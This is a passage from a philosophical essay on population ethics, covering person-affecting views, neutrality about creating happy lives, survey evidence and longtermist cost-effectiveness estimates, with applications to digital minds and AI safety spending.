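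People often compare this sort of verdict to a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, he ordered apple, but when the waitress said there was also cherry, he switched to blueberry. A reader who replied to Adelstein's 2025 essay pointed out that the joke is a poor comparison for a choice between creating nobody, Bob at 5 or Bob at 10. Morgenbesser picks something from the longer menu that he had passed over on the shorter one. Someone who won't create Bob at 5 once 10 is possible only gives up an option that she could have chosen from the shorter menu. Economists distinguish these two failures of consistency, and the reader thinks many of them find the second much less troubling.

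This holds for Amy and Bobby as well, so losers dislodging winners is the least bad of Thornley's three results. The new option also explains the change, because Amy could have had more than 1 only when it was available. The explanation is incomplete, since the only way to give her more was wrong. Even so, this result is much easier to accept than giving Amy 1 when she and Bobby could both have had 10.

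Wide views face a different problem when the choices come one after the other. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, we first decide whether to create Amy with a welfare of 1. We lock in that choice, and then decide whether to create Bobby with a welfare of 100. Each decision is only about whether to create one person with a good life, so person-affecting views permit either option both times. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we get the outcome that wide views forbid when we must choose between creating her and creating him.

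Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby. If a wide view permits us to pull both, in that order, its defenders have to explain why pulling both becomes wrong when somebody ties the levers together. If the view instead forbids us to create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we can't advise a friend on having a baby until we know about every child she has had or could have had. If she once passed up the chance of a happier child, the view may now forbid her to have a child whose life would be wonderful.

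Some defenders seek a middle position, that the sequence is wrong only if we foresaw both choices or planned it from the start. This is how we judge people who are careless about their future children. If a couple have a child in poor health because they think it is their only chance, they do nothing wrong by not having another when a better chance turns up. Thornley argues that any such view still has to make right and wrong depend on whether the levers are tied together or on past choices. Otherwise, we would always have a duty to create Bobby.

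Thornley treats both kinds of dependence as absurd, but they are not equally bad. Tying the levers does change the choice, because it removes two outcomes, the one with both people and the one with neither. But it is less clear why those outcomes should matter when the only thing wrong with creating Amy alone is that we could have created Bobby alone.

Neither horn of the dilemma bears directly on AI, but the one about wide views affects how far those views support replacement. In the gentle version of World B, wide views required us to choose happier digital minds over human descendants, but that assumed a single choice. Suppose instead that we have human children now and decide about digital minds a century later. A permissive wide view lets us have the children and then decline to create the minds, whereas a restrictive one obliges us to create the minds once we have had the children.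 Whether a wide view supports replacement could therefore depend on how many decisions the transition involves, which seems a poor basis for either side's case.

### Anna divides

Thornley's fission argument applies person-affecting views to a case in which one person becomes two. Surgeons could leave Anna alone, and her life would have a welfare of 80. Or they could let her live to a welfare of 70, then split her brain and put each half into a copy of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each remember being Anna and go on to have a welfare of 100.

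If Lefty and Righty count as new people, their good lives give us no reason to create them, and a hard view forbids the split because Anna drops from 80 to 70. That seems wrong, since having either one alone would be as good as survival for Anna. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. If Lefty and Righty don't count as new people, their happiness counts in full. We could then be required to split everyone alive into a vast number of people with lives barely worth living, which is very close to the Repugnant Conclusion that person-affecting views seemed to avoid.

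Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight each doesn't help. Suppose Anna has 10 before the split, and Lefty and Righty have 60 each afterwards. At half weight, the total is 70, less than the 80 she would have without a split. Thornley argues that the split is still better for her, because a split giving Lefty 90 and Righty 10 would be better for her than no split, and 60 each would be better still.

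One person becoming two is a thought experiment for humans, but it might be routine for digital minds, since copying a running program could leave two minds that both remember being the original. A person-affecting view would give us a reason to make happy copies if it treats them as continuations of the original mind, but not if it treats them as new people. This matters because copying is the simplest way for digital minds' total welfare to exceed humanity's. Thornley has some sympathy with the idea that there is no fact about which description is right, and that our duties can't depend on a question without an answer.

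The fission argument shows that person-affecting views lose some of their advantage over the total view, but not that it is good to create a stranger. A defender of person-affecting views can instead blame another assumption, such as that we should add up welfare. But her opponents can then blame the same assumption for the Repugnant Conclusion, so she can't count that conclusion against them alone.

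### Being glad to have lived

Many people reject neutrality because they think a wonderful life is worth creating for the sake of the person who would live it, not because of any puzzle. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Adelstein quotes, says his objection comes from a kind of love for life. He lists friends, cities, oceans and a curb where he used to sit after school, and says that the chance to have been alive among them seems "incredibly precious".

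Carlsmith then imagines a man called Wilbur, who has a machine that can show him a possible person's whole life and create that person. Wilbur can spend a few tedious hours operating the machine to create Carlsmith, or take a pleasant walk to a café. If Wilbur gives up the walk, Carlsmith would thank him as he would thank someone who had saved his life. Carlsmith next imagines using the machine himself to create a man called Michael, who would grow up, fall in love, raise children and die grateful for it all. He finds that he is far from neutral about whether Michael gets to live. He appeals to something like the golden rule, but he does not say that he would be obliged to create Michael or would wrong him by going for the walk.

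This is persuasive about what it would mean for Michael to live, but it doesn't prove that Carlsmith's gratitude to Wilbur was a reason for Wilbur to act, since nobody would have felt let down if Wilbur had gone to the café. People also differ in how they feel about existing. One reader told Adelstein that he is happy and enjoys his life but feels no gratitude for existing, and that imagining worlds without him doesn't bother him at all. He suggests that the disagreement may be psychological. Carlsmith has similarly wondered whether people drawn to neutrality might be more ambivalent about life.

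Adelstein argues that the usual case for neutrality also proves too much. Its defenders say that creating people can't make them better off, because otherwise they would not have existed. By the same logic, he says, bringing someone back from the dead would do her no good. The comparison is weak, since a revived person exists in both outcomes and has a longer life in one of them. He also argues that the same logic makes it fine to create people in order to torture them, which is the familiar challenge to explain the procreation asymmetry.

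The scale of the numbers also affects people's intuitions. Adelstein quotes a 2016 example from Pummer, in which pressing a button would create billions of happy people on Eden-like planets without burdening anyone. Pummer thought then that it would be wrong not to press it, but he now thinks that their happiness would permit us to create them and could never require it. Thornley gives an example in which everyone alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no future generations unless you put up with the slight discomfort of scratching your finger. If only welfare counts, a hard view forbids you to scratch it, while a soft view permits you to but doesn't require it.

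William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers, that creating flourishing lives is good. He says that any argument for why it is bad to create a life of suffering would also be a good argument for why it is good to create a flourishing one. He also finds it intuitive that the world is at least a little better for the existence of happy children who go on to live rewarding lives.

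Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who gives priority to reducing suffering, objects to both points. He says some arguments that miserable lives are bad don't support the claim that happy lives are good. For instance, one can think that suffering is always a problem, while the absence of pleasure is a problem only if somebody is deprived of it. On some theories, happiness is just the absence of craving and other troubles, so neither a contented person nor an unborn one lacks anything. He adds that MacAskill's children already exist. Most people with asymmetric views agree that it is good for them to go on living happily, but it doesn't follow that creating them was good.

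Vinding is right that MacAskill's claim about "any" argument is too strong. But the theories Vinding offers instead also have problems. If happiness is only the absence of trouble, we have no reason to give a contented person great joy, and many people who favour making existing people happy would find that too bleak.

Vinding's more serious charge is that the chapter omits the question of whether happy lives can make up for terrible ones. A very large future might contain trillions of beings in unrelenting agony, even if they were a small minority. MacAskill has said elsewhere that the strongest objection to his own view is that enough lives barely worth living could outweigh any number of hellish ones. The chapter doesn't discuss this objection, although it covers the Repugnant Conclusion at some length. It also describes a way of acting under moral uncertainty that, according to Vinding,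 gives no weight to asymmetric views. Even someone who accepts every argument for creating happy people still has to decide whether their lives can make up for terrible ones, and the answer matters a good deal for a civilisation of digital minds that could copy its mistakes a trillion times.

### Every theory of population has a price

Defenders of person-affecting views can reply that the alternatives also have unpleasant implications. The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The critical-level view avoids this by counting lives below a threshold against a population, but it leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. With a threshold of 0.5, adding a hundred people with welfare of 0.1 lowers the score by 40, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 10.5. On this view, it would therefore be better to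 add the one miserable life than the hundred lives worth living.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition on a short list of conditions that seem hard to deny, such as avoiding conclusions like these. A person-affecting theorist can therefore say that an absurd result is not enough to refute her view, because every theory has one.

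The theorems don't show that all theories are equally bad, and people can still argue over which condition to drop. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) defends a way to escape both conclusions while keeping the standard axioms of population economics. It also considers whether a milder version of the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant, since a huge population of people slightly above a threshold might be desirable if the threshold is high enough.

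Adelstein thinks person-affecting views are still the worst option, partly because he doesn't mind the Repugnant Conclusion. Many of his thirteen objections to them are variations on two claims, that neutrality can't mean equality and that what we may do depends on our other options. A philosopher who accepts both claims has answered much of his list, but not the case of the 70 and 300 extra years or the one about the finger.

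### What people say when researchers ask them

Both sides claim that common sense supports them. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) tested this by asking members of the public to judge populations of happy and unhappy people. On one of their questions, participants were as positive about creating a new happy person as they were negative about creating a new unhappy one. MacAskill reports this finding in his book.

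Other findings from the same project point the other way. On average, participants thought happy people had to outnumber unhappy ones by at least three to one for a population's existence to be better than its non-existence. They also preferred small unhappy populations to large ones more strongly than they preferred large happy populations to small ones, and this difference grew with population size, especially above a billion.

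The wording of the question made a big difference. In one pilot, the researchers asked 172 people how many happy people a new world would need, alongside ten who generally suffer, before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 100 happy people for every one who suffered. In another pilot, 101 people read about a machine that could create one new person, and rated its doing so from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). Those who read about a happy person gave an average of 4.4, barely above the midpoint of 4, and those who read about an unhappy person gave 1.4. When the machine would instead prevent a person from existing, the averages were 3.1 for a happy person and 5.5 for an unhappy one.

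These pilot results look like the procreation asymmetry, though not quite like neutrality, since participants thought it somewhat bad to prevent a happy person from existing. One of the researchers warned against relying on any single framing, because details that should be morally irrelevant changed the answers so much.

Caviola's team asked what share of a population had to be happy for the population to be good overall. The intensity of the happiness and suffering made surprisingly little difference to the answers.

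| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest bliss imaginable | Worst suffering imaginable | 72% |
| Greatest bliss imaginable | Extremely mild suffering | 62% |
| Extremely mild happiness | Worst suffering imaginable | 82% |

Taken literally, the bottom row means that 82 people who are very slightly happy make up for 18 in the worst agony imaginable, which few people would accept on reflection. The top two rows are almost as odd, since replacing the worst agony with a mild nuisance lowers the required share of happy people by only ten points. People may be reacting to the words "happy" and "unhappy" and hardly at all to how happy or unhappy the people are, so their answers are weak support for any theory of population ethics, including an asymmetric one.

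There is less evidence about effective altruists, and some of it concerns a different question. The EA Survey, which polls people in the movement, asked whether most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. About 47% disagreed and 22% agreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. Among the most engaged members, about a third agreed and about a third disagreed.

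The 47% figure doesn't measure how many people reject the creation premise. Someone might disagree with the statement because they think creating happy beings adds no value, but they might also doubt that computers can have experiences or expect humans to keep control of the future. Agreeing with the statement doesn't make someone a successionist either, since a person can expect most future value to be digital and still want humans to survive alongside it.

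## Can someone who holds these views still give priority to the long-term future?

If humanity survives, there might be 10¹⁶ future people, the figure Thomas uses in his 2019 talk. That is more than a million for each person alive now. On the total view, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10 billion lives, compared with about 8,000 if only present people count.

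Malaria charities can save 8,000 people more cheaply. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses a figure of about $4,000 per life saved by handing out bednets, which comes to $32 million for 8,000 people. At the same price per life, saving 10 billion people would justify spending $40 trillion, roughly a third of what the world produces in a year.

Responding to MacAskill in *Boston Review* in 2022, the philosopher Kieran Setiya argued that if neutrality is right, extra lives don't make the world better by themselves, so "our ethical equations are not swamped by small risks of extinction" (quoted in Steele). He grants that we may be doing much less than we should about pandemics and nuclear war. But he thinks we should care about how well people's lives go, whoever they turn out to be, and not about how many good lives there are.

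### Saving only the people already here

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our most important decisions matter more than their near-term effects. They estimate how many lives $100 spent on preventing catastrophes would save, with bednets as the benchmark. The answer depends on how many future people we expect. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and their most cautious, which leaves out digital minds and space settlement, is 10¹⁴. The last column below uses their assumptions about risk and cost but counts only the eight billion people alive today.

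| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁴ future people | Present people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 100 | 0.008 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 0.02 | 0.0000015 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.00003 | 0.000000002 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The last column slightly undervalues pandemic and asteroid work because it counts only disasters that kill everyone. Better health systems would also stop many smaller outbreaks, which would account for most of their benefit to present people.

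AI safety spending comes surprisingly close to bednets in present lives saved per dollar. The estimate of 0.008 lives per $100 assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is only 0.1% this century, which Greaves and MacAskill call highly conservative, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. The median AI researcher in a survey they cite put the risk at 5%. With that figure, $100 would save 0.4 present lives, sixteen times as many as bednets. If we count years of life instead of lives, the advantage falls to about nine times, since a child saved from malaria may live another 70 years and the average person alive today has about 40 left. The cost estimate dates from 2021, when the one major foundation focused on the problem was spending under $30 million a year on it, so an extra billion may reduce the risk by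 less now.

Someone who gives no weight to future people could still put AI safety first if she thinks the danger is great enough. She would have to weigh that danger against the lives that faster progress might save, as Bostrom does.

AI safety spending is easier to justify for governments than for charities, because governments already spend far more than $4,000 to prevent a death at home. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, $1 billion spent on AI safety would prevent about 3,400 American deaths on average, a benefit worth $34 billion to Americans alone at that rate.

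Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on it. In their view, the usual longtermist argument goes too far. It also implies that we should reduce existential risk even when doing so places extreme burdens on the present generation, and democratic governments can't base policy on that. They would let governments add whatever citizens are willing to pay out of altruism.

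Not every project passes this test. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. If 100 trillion people are yet to live, the system would cost $400 per expected life saved. Counting only people alive today, it would save an expected 4,000 lives at $5 million each. That would be good value if every country paid its share and valued lives at the American rate. It would be very poor value if America paid for it alone, because it would save only about 170 American lives in expectation.

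### Fewer terrible lives

Under neutrality, the longtermist's sum still counts bad future lives but not good ones. Suppose one person in 100,000 is miserable, as in Holtug's example, throughout a future of 10¹⁶ people. That would be 100 billion miserable people, about twelve for each person alive today. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting their number by 1% would prevent a million miserable lives on average. If a miserable life is as bad as an early death, someone with asymmetric views should value this project 125 times as much as the one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk.

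Thomas ends his talk by saying that a great many views would support work to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, even though the asymmetry seems to make the long run matter less.

On Thomas's theory, low probabilities don't weaken the argument. He shows that three principles are enough to extend any theory about choices without risk to choices with risk. Under the first, only each person's own chances matter, so if a coin toss decides Adam's welfare, we can swap heads and tails for him without changing what we ought to do. Under the second, we can also swap people's positions within any one result of the toss. Under the third, we can also scale the whole choice up by giving everyone clones with the same interests. Under these principles, Thomas's wide, hard rule keeps its form but uses expected numbers of people and expected welfare.

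The same arithmetic is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent extinction. In the example, cutting the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 present people and adds 100,000 miserable ones. If nothing offsets the misery, reducing extinction risk does more harm than good whenever more than about one future life in 1.25 million is bad. The usual response is to let good lives make up for bad ones.

Pummer develops one version of this in detail. He holds that the suffering in a life is a reason not to create it, even if the life would be well worth living, and that this reason can make creating it wrong. In his view, happiness can make creating a life permissible but not obligatory. If Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, the suffering counts against creating her, but the happiness makes it permissible.

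Other people's happiness can help too, though less. Pummer thinks it is permissible to create billions of very happy people on a distant planet even if doing so also creates one slightly miserable person. He suspects it is still permissible if that person would suffer for 60 years, but he doesn't think any number of marginally happy people could justify that suffering.

Pummer's priority is broader than Thomas's, because Thomas thinks a life gives us reason not to create it only if it is bad overall. Pummer also counts grief and chronic pain in good lives, and would count a painful flaw copied into millions of otherwise happy digital minds.

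The cruder kind of offsetting that Shulman and Bostrom mention requires only that the future's total welfare stay above zero. A future with 99,999 happy people for every miserable one meets this requirement. But once the total is safely above zero, the requirement gives us no reason to prevent more misery, so someone who holds it needs a further principle to care about the 100 billion. If the total is below zero, adding happy minds might take fewer resources than preventing enough misery to meet the requirement.

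### Better lives for whoever comes next

Some disasters would leave the future full of people but make their lives worse. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. A nudge makes little lasting difference while the ball is on the turf, but if the ball falls into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and another is a regime that advanced AI makes permanent, since software can copy itself to new machines and so outlast any one of them.

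Greaves and MacAskill respond to the charge that strong longtermism depends on the total view. They concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on it, but deny that the case for steering AI does, because the future population will be large whether or not we steer AI. Greaves and colleagues conclude that people drawn to person-affecting, asymmetric or pessimistic views should still be strong longtermists.

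Someone who holds a wide view can still give priority to the long-term future. Suppose 10¹⁶ people will come after us in any case, each with a welfare of 1,000 if things go well and 100 if a bad regime takes permanent control. On a wide view, cutting the chance of the bad regime by one in a million is worth 9 trillion units of welfare, equivalent to 9 billion lives at 1,000 each. That is nearly as much as the same cut in extinction risk is worth on the total view.

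On a narrow view, those 9 billion lives count for almost nothing, because the two regimes would contain different people. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill call narrow views implausible for this reason. They may be right, but then their argument is robust only across views on which the quality of future lives matters regardless of who lives them. The narrow views they dismiss are also the ones that gave the strongest grounds for protecting humanity from World B.

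Someone who gives priority to the long-term future must also decide which way to steer it. Greaves and MacAskill list an AI takeover among the catastrophes, though they accept that the AIs might have moral status and that the value of such a future would depend largely on the ruling system's goals. Wide views, which prefer World B, make the direction of AI extremely important, but the future they favour need not include humans.

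Pummer offers a partial answer for someone who thinks an act can be wrong only because of how it affects particular people. In realistic cases, worse-off people are usually worse off partly because they suffer more, and their suffering counts against creating them. So we ought to cut emissions if unchecked warming would produce people who suffer more than the different people who would exist if we cut them.

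Investing in vaccines is harder to justify on these views, because longer lives usually contain more suffering as well as more happiness. Pummer imagines that if we invest in vaccines, future people will die at 60, and if we don't, the same number of different people will die at 40. He adds a principle on which the extra happiness partly "silences" the reason that suffering gives against the longer lives. If the longer lives contain nine months of suffering and the shorter ones six, we ought to invest, provided that 20 more years of happiness silence more than three months of suffering.

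Pummer accepts that if no suffering is involved, we may create whichever person we like. He asks us to imagine Amy appearing fully grown on an uninhabited planet, where she enjoys the food and the mathematics, is never in pain or even bored, and is content to live for only 40 years, when we could instead have created someone who would live for 60. Such a life takes some effort to imagine for a human, but it is a fairly ordinary specification for a digital mind. So on Pummer's view, an engineer who could design minds incapable of suffering would do nothing wrong by choosing the less happy design.

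All these calculations multiply small chances by huge numbers, and some people object to that regardless of their views on possible people. Karri Heikkinen (2022) argues that strong longtermism conflicts deeply with views that limit how far we may add up benefits to different people, and is therefore less robust than Greaves and MacAskill claim. Someone who holds such a view could reject the argument from the 9 billion lives even if she accepts that future people matter as much as we do.

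### Living long enough to see it

A person who cares only about present people could still care about the far future if some of those people will still exist then. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen explore whether they might. Prudential longtermism is true of you if our acts affect your expected well-being mainly through their effects in the far future, which Gustafsson and Kosonen take to start in 100 years.

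The argument begins with anti-ageing treatment. Without it, a 30-year-old American can expect to live about 50 more years. If it worked for her, and her risk of death stayed at the rate for Americans aged 30 to 31, about 0.13% a year, she could expect to live about 770 more. If the chance that the treatment works for her is above 8%, most of the years she can expect to live are more than a century away.

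On this argument, the far future matters overwhelmingly for someone alive today only if it holds 10,000 times as many of her expected years as the next century does, which requires a life expectancy of about a million years. Anti-ageing treatments can't provide that, because an accident would kill her long before then. Uploading might, if scanning her brain and running it on a computer would produce a conscious mind that continued her life.

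Even then, because memories fade, the value of a very long life soon levels off if each year of a simulation matters to her only as far as it is connected with the years before. That value would keep growing enough only if the mind retained 99.9999% of its psychology every year.

Copying avoids this, because one scan could give her thousands of successors, each of whom could have more. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the copies' welfare adds up for her. They compare one copy that lives happily for four years with two that each live happily for three. Adding a second copy that lives for one year seems no worse for her than having only the four-year copy. Having two copies that live three years each seems better for her than having one that lives four and one that lives one, so it must also be better than having only the four-year copy. Repeating these steps leads to a personal version of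 the Repugnant Conclusion, which Gustafsson and Kosonen accept.

If this is right, longtermism follows from many theories that would not otherwise support it, including person-affecting utilitarianism and the ordinary morality of putting family and friends first. The priorities would be somewhat different, though. Extinction would be much worse for present people, since they might lose a million years of life rather than forty. But dying before the technology arrived would be much worse for them too, so Gustafsson and Kosonen would put more money into life extension and accept more risk from AI than ordinary longtermists do.

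Copies count in full if they continue an existing person, as in Thornley's case of Anna. Someone with person-affecting views could therefore favour a future full of digital minds, as long as they all continued people alive now.

The argument depends on simulations being conscious, copying counting as survival, and the technology arriving in time. Gustafsson and Kosonen don't claim that any of this is likely, only that small chances of such long lives are enough. The 8% figure also measures only when a person's expected years would fall, not whether anything we do now would much affect them.

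### When extra lives cancel everything

Setiya hoped that neutrality would return us to something near common sense. Katie Steele, who also has a chapter on the subject in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, argues that it won't. She starts from Broome's point that neutrality is "greedy". To make it less so, she drops the person-affecting way of comparing populations of the same size and ranks them by total welfare instead.

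| Outcome | 8 billion present people | Later people |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet end | 1,000 each | None |
| Barely good lives added | 1,000 each | 1 trillion, just above 0 |
| Sacrifice | 10 each | 1 trillion, at 8 each |

The second outcome, which adds the barely good lives, is no worse than the quiet end. The sacrifice has the same number of people as the second outcome and slightly higher total wellbeing, so it is better than that outcome and can't be worse than the quiet end. This means that a trillion lives barely worth living are enough to offset eight billion people losing nearly everything.

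Gains disappear in the same way, and Steele finds this the more disturbing half.

| Outcome | 8 billion present people | Later people |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10 each | None |
| Peace | 1,000 each | 1 trillion, at 1,000 each |
| Catastrophe with successors | 10 each | 1 trillion, at 1,010 each |

The third outcome differs from the catastrophe only by extra good lives, so it is not better than the catastrophe. But it is better than peace, since it has the same number of people and more welfare. So peace can't be better than the catastrophe. Giving extra weight to the worse off does little to avoid this conclusion. If we add up the square roots of people's welfare, we only have to raise the 1,010 to about 1,015 for the argument to still work.

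Setiya said that in Parfit's comparison, many people would see a greater gap between peace and the death of 99% of humanity than between that and extinction. Steele replies that neutrality doesn't even make peace better than extinction. *Puzzles for Everyone* similarly objects that a theory of value should at least rank a utopia above a barren rock.

The greed can even reach the prevention of suffering, which looked like the safest priority of all. Suppose Adam has 10 whatever happens.

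| Outcome | Abel | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | −3 | – | – |
| X | – | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | – |
| Z | −3 | 8 | – |

X and Y contain the same number of people at the same levels, so they are equally good. Z has a higher total than Y, so it is better than both. But Z only adds Eve's good life to W, so it isn't better than W. Therefore X isn't better than W either, which means that replacing one miserable person with two happy ones is not an improvement.

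One neutralist reply is that offsetting a loss is weaker than outweighing it, so if the sacrifice and the quiet end are incomparable, nobody has a duty to make the sacrifice. Steele accepts this distinction, which is important for present people, but it gives them no argument against somebody who prefers the trillion.

Another option is to stop ranking whole outcomes and ask what we ought to do. Pummer's theory does this, and it deals with the lost gains quite well. He imagines a button that saves Fred from a broken toe and, as a side effect, creates Amy, whose life would have 60 good years and six bad months. He thinks you must press it, because Amy's happiness cancels the reason her bad months give against creating her, which leaves only the reason to spare Fred's toe. By the same reasoning, we ought to choose peace over catastrophe, since peace is better for everyone alive and the good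 lives that follow don't count against it.

Offset losses are harder for Pummer. He describes a choice between saving 100 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy people, which is 100 billion people on average. If permitting reasons grew in proportion to the expected number of people, it would be permissible to let the 100 die. Pummer doesn't think he has to accept that, and he leaves open how such reasons add up. But he finds it plausible that we could permissibly let the 100 die if the 10²⁰ were very likely to exist.

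Someone with a hard view can deny that new lives ever make up for losses to existing people. But then their ranking of outcomes is, again, either circular or dependent on which options are available. Dependence on the options is easier to accept when someone chooses the outcome than when an event determines it. If an asteroid rather than a government determines which of the three outcomes we get, nobody has any options, and it is odd to say that whether peace is better than catastrophe depends on what else the asteroid could have caused.

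The last reply is to put a ceiling on the neutral range, as some versions of Rabinowicz's view do. If lives at 1,000 are above the ceiling, peace is better than catastrophe after all. But super-beneficiaries are above it too, so adding them would also make the world better.

Steele thinks some version of neutrality may be defensible, but she advises people who find longtermism too demanding to challenge its empirical assumptions instead, by asking whether we really face choices in which a sacrifice now would predictably help so many people later. She compares longtermism to Peter Singer's argument that we should give far more to the global poor. She thinks the surprising part of each argument is the claim that we break the moral principle behind it all the time.

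The table compares what these views imply for four priorities. In the first column, 10 billion and 8,000 are the values of a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk.

| View | Preventing extinction | Preventing future suffering | Making good future lives better | Creating happy digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 billion lives | High | High | A strong reason to |
| Narrow | 8,000 lives | High | Almost none | No duty, and hard views forbid it at a cost to existing people |
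| Wide | 8,000 lives | High | High | No duty to add them, but a duty to prefer them to less happy successors |
| Complaints only, with no offsetting | Harmful if more than 1 life in 1.25 million is bad | High | Almost none | A reason against if any would have bad lives |
| Pummer | 8,000 lives | High, including suffering in good lives | High where suffering is involved | Optional, unless they would suffer too much |
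| Future welfare must stay above zero | 8,000 lives | High only while the total is below zero | High only while the total is below zero | Required if needed to offset bad lives |
| Present people only, with a chance of very long lives | 8,000 much longer lives, weighed against speed | Their own only | Their own only | Copies of existing people |
| Greedy neutrality | Neither better nor worse | Extra good lives can cancel it | High if the number of people stays the same | Neither better nor worse |
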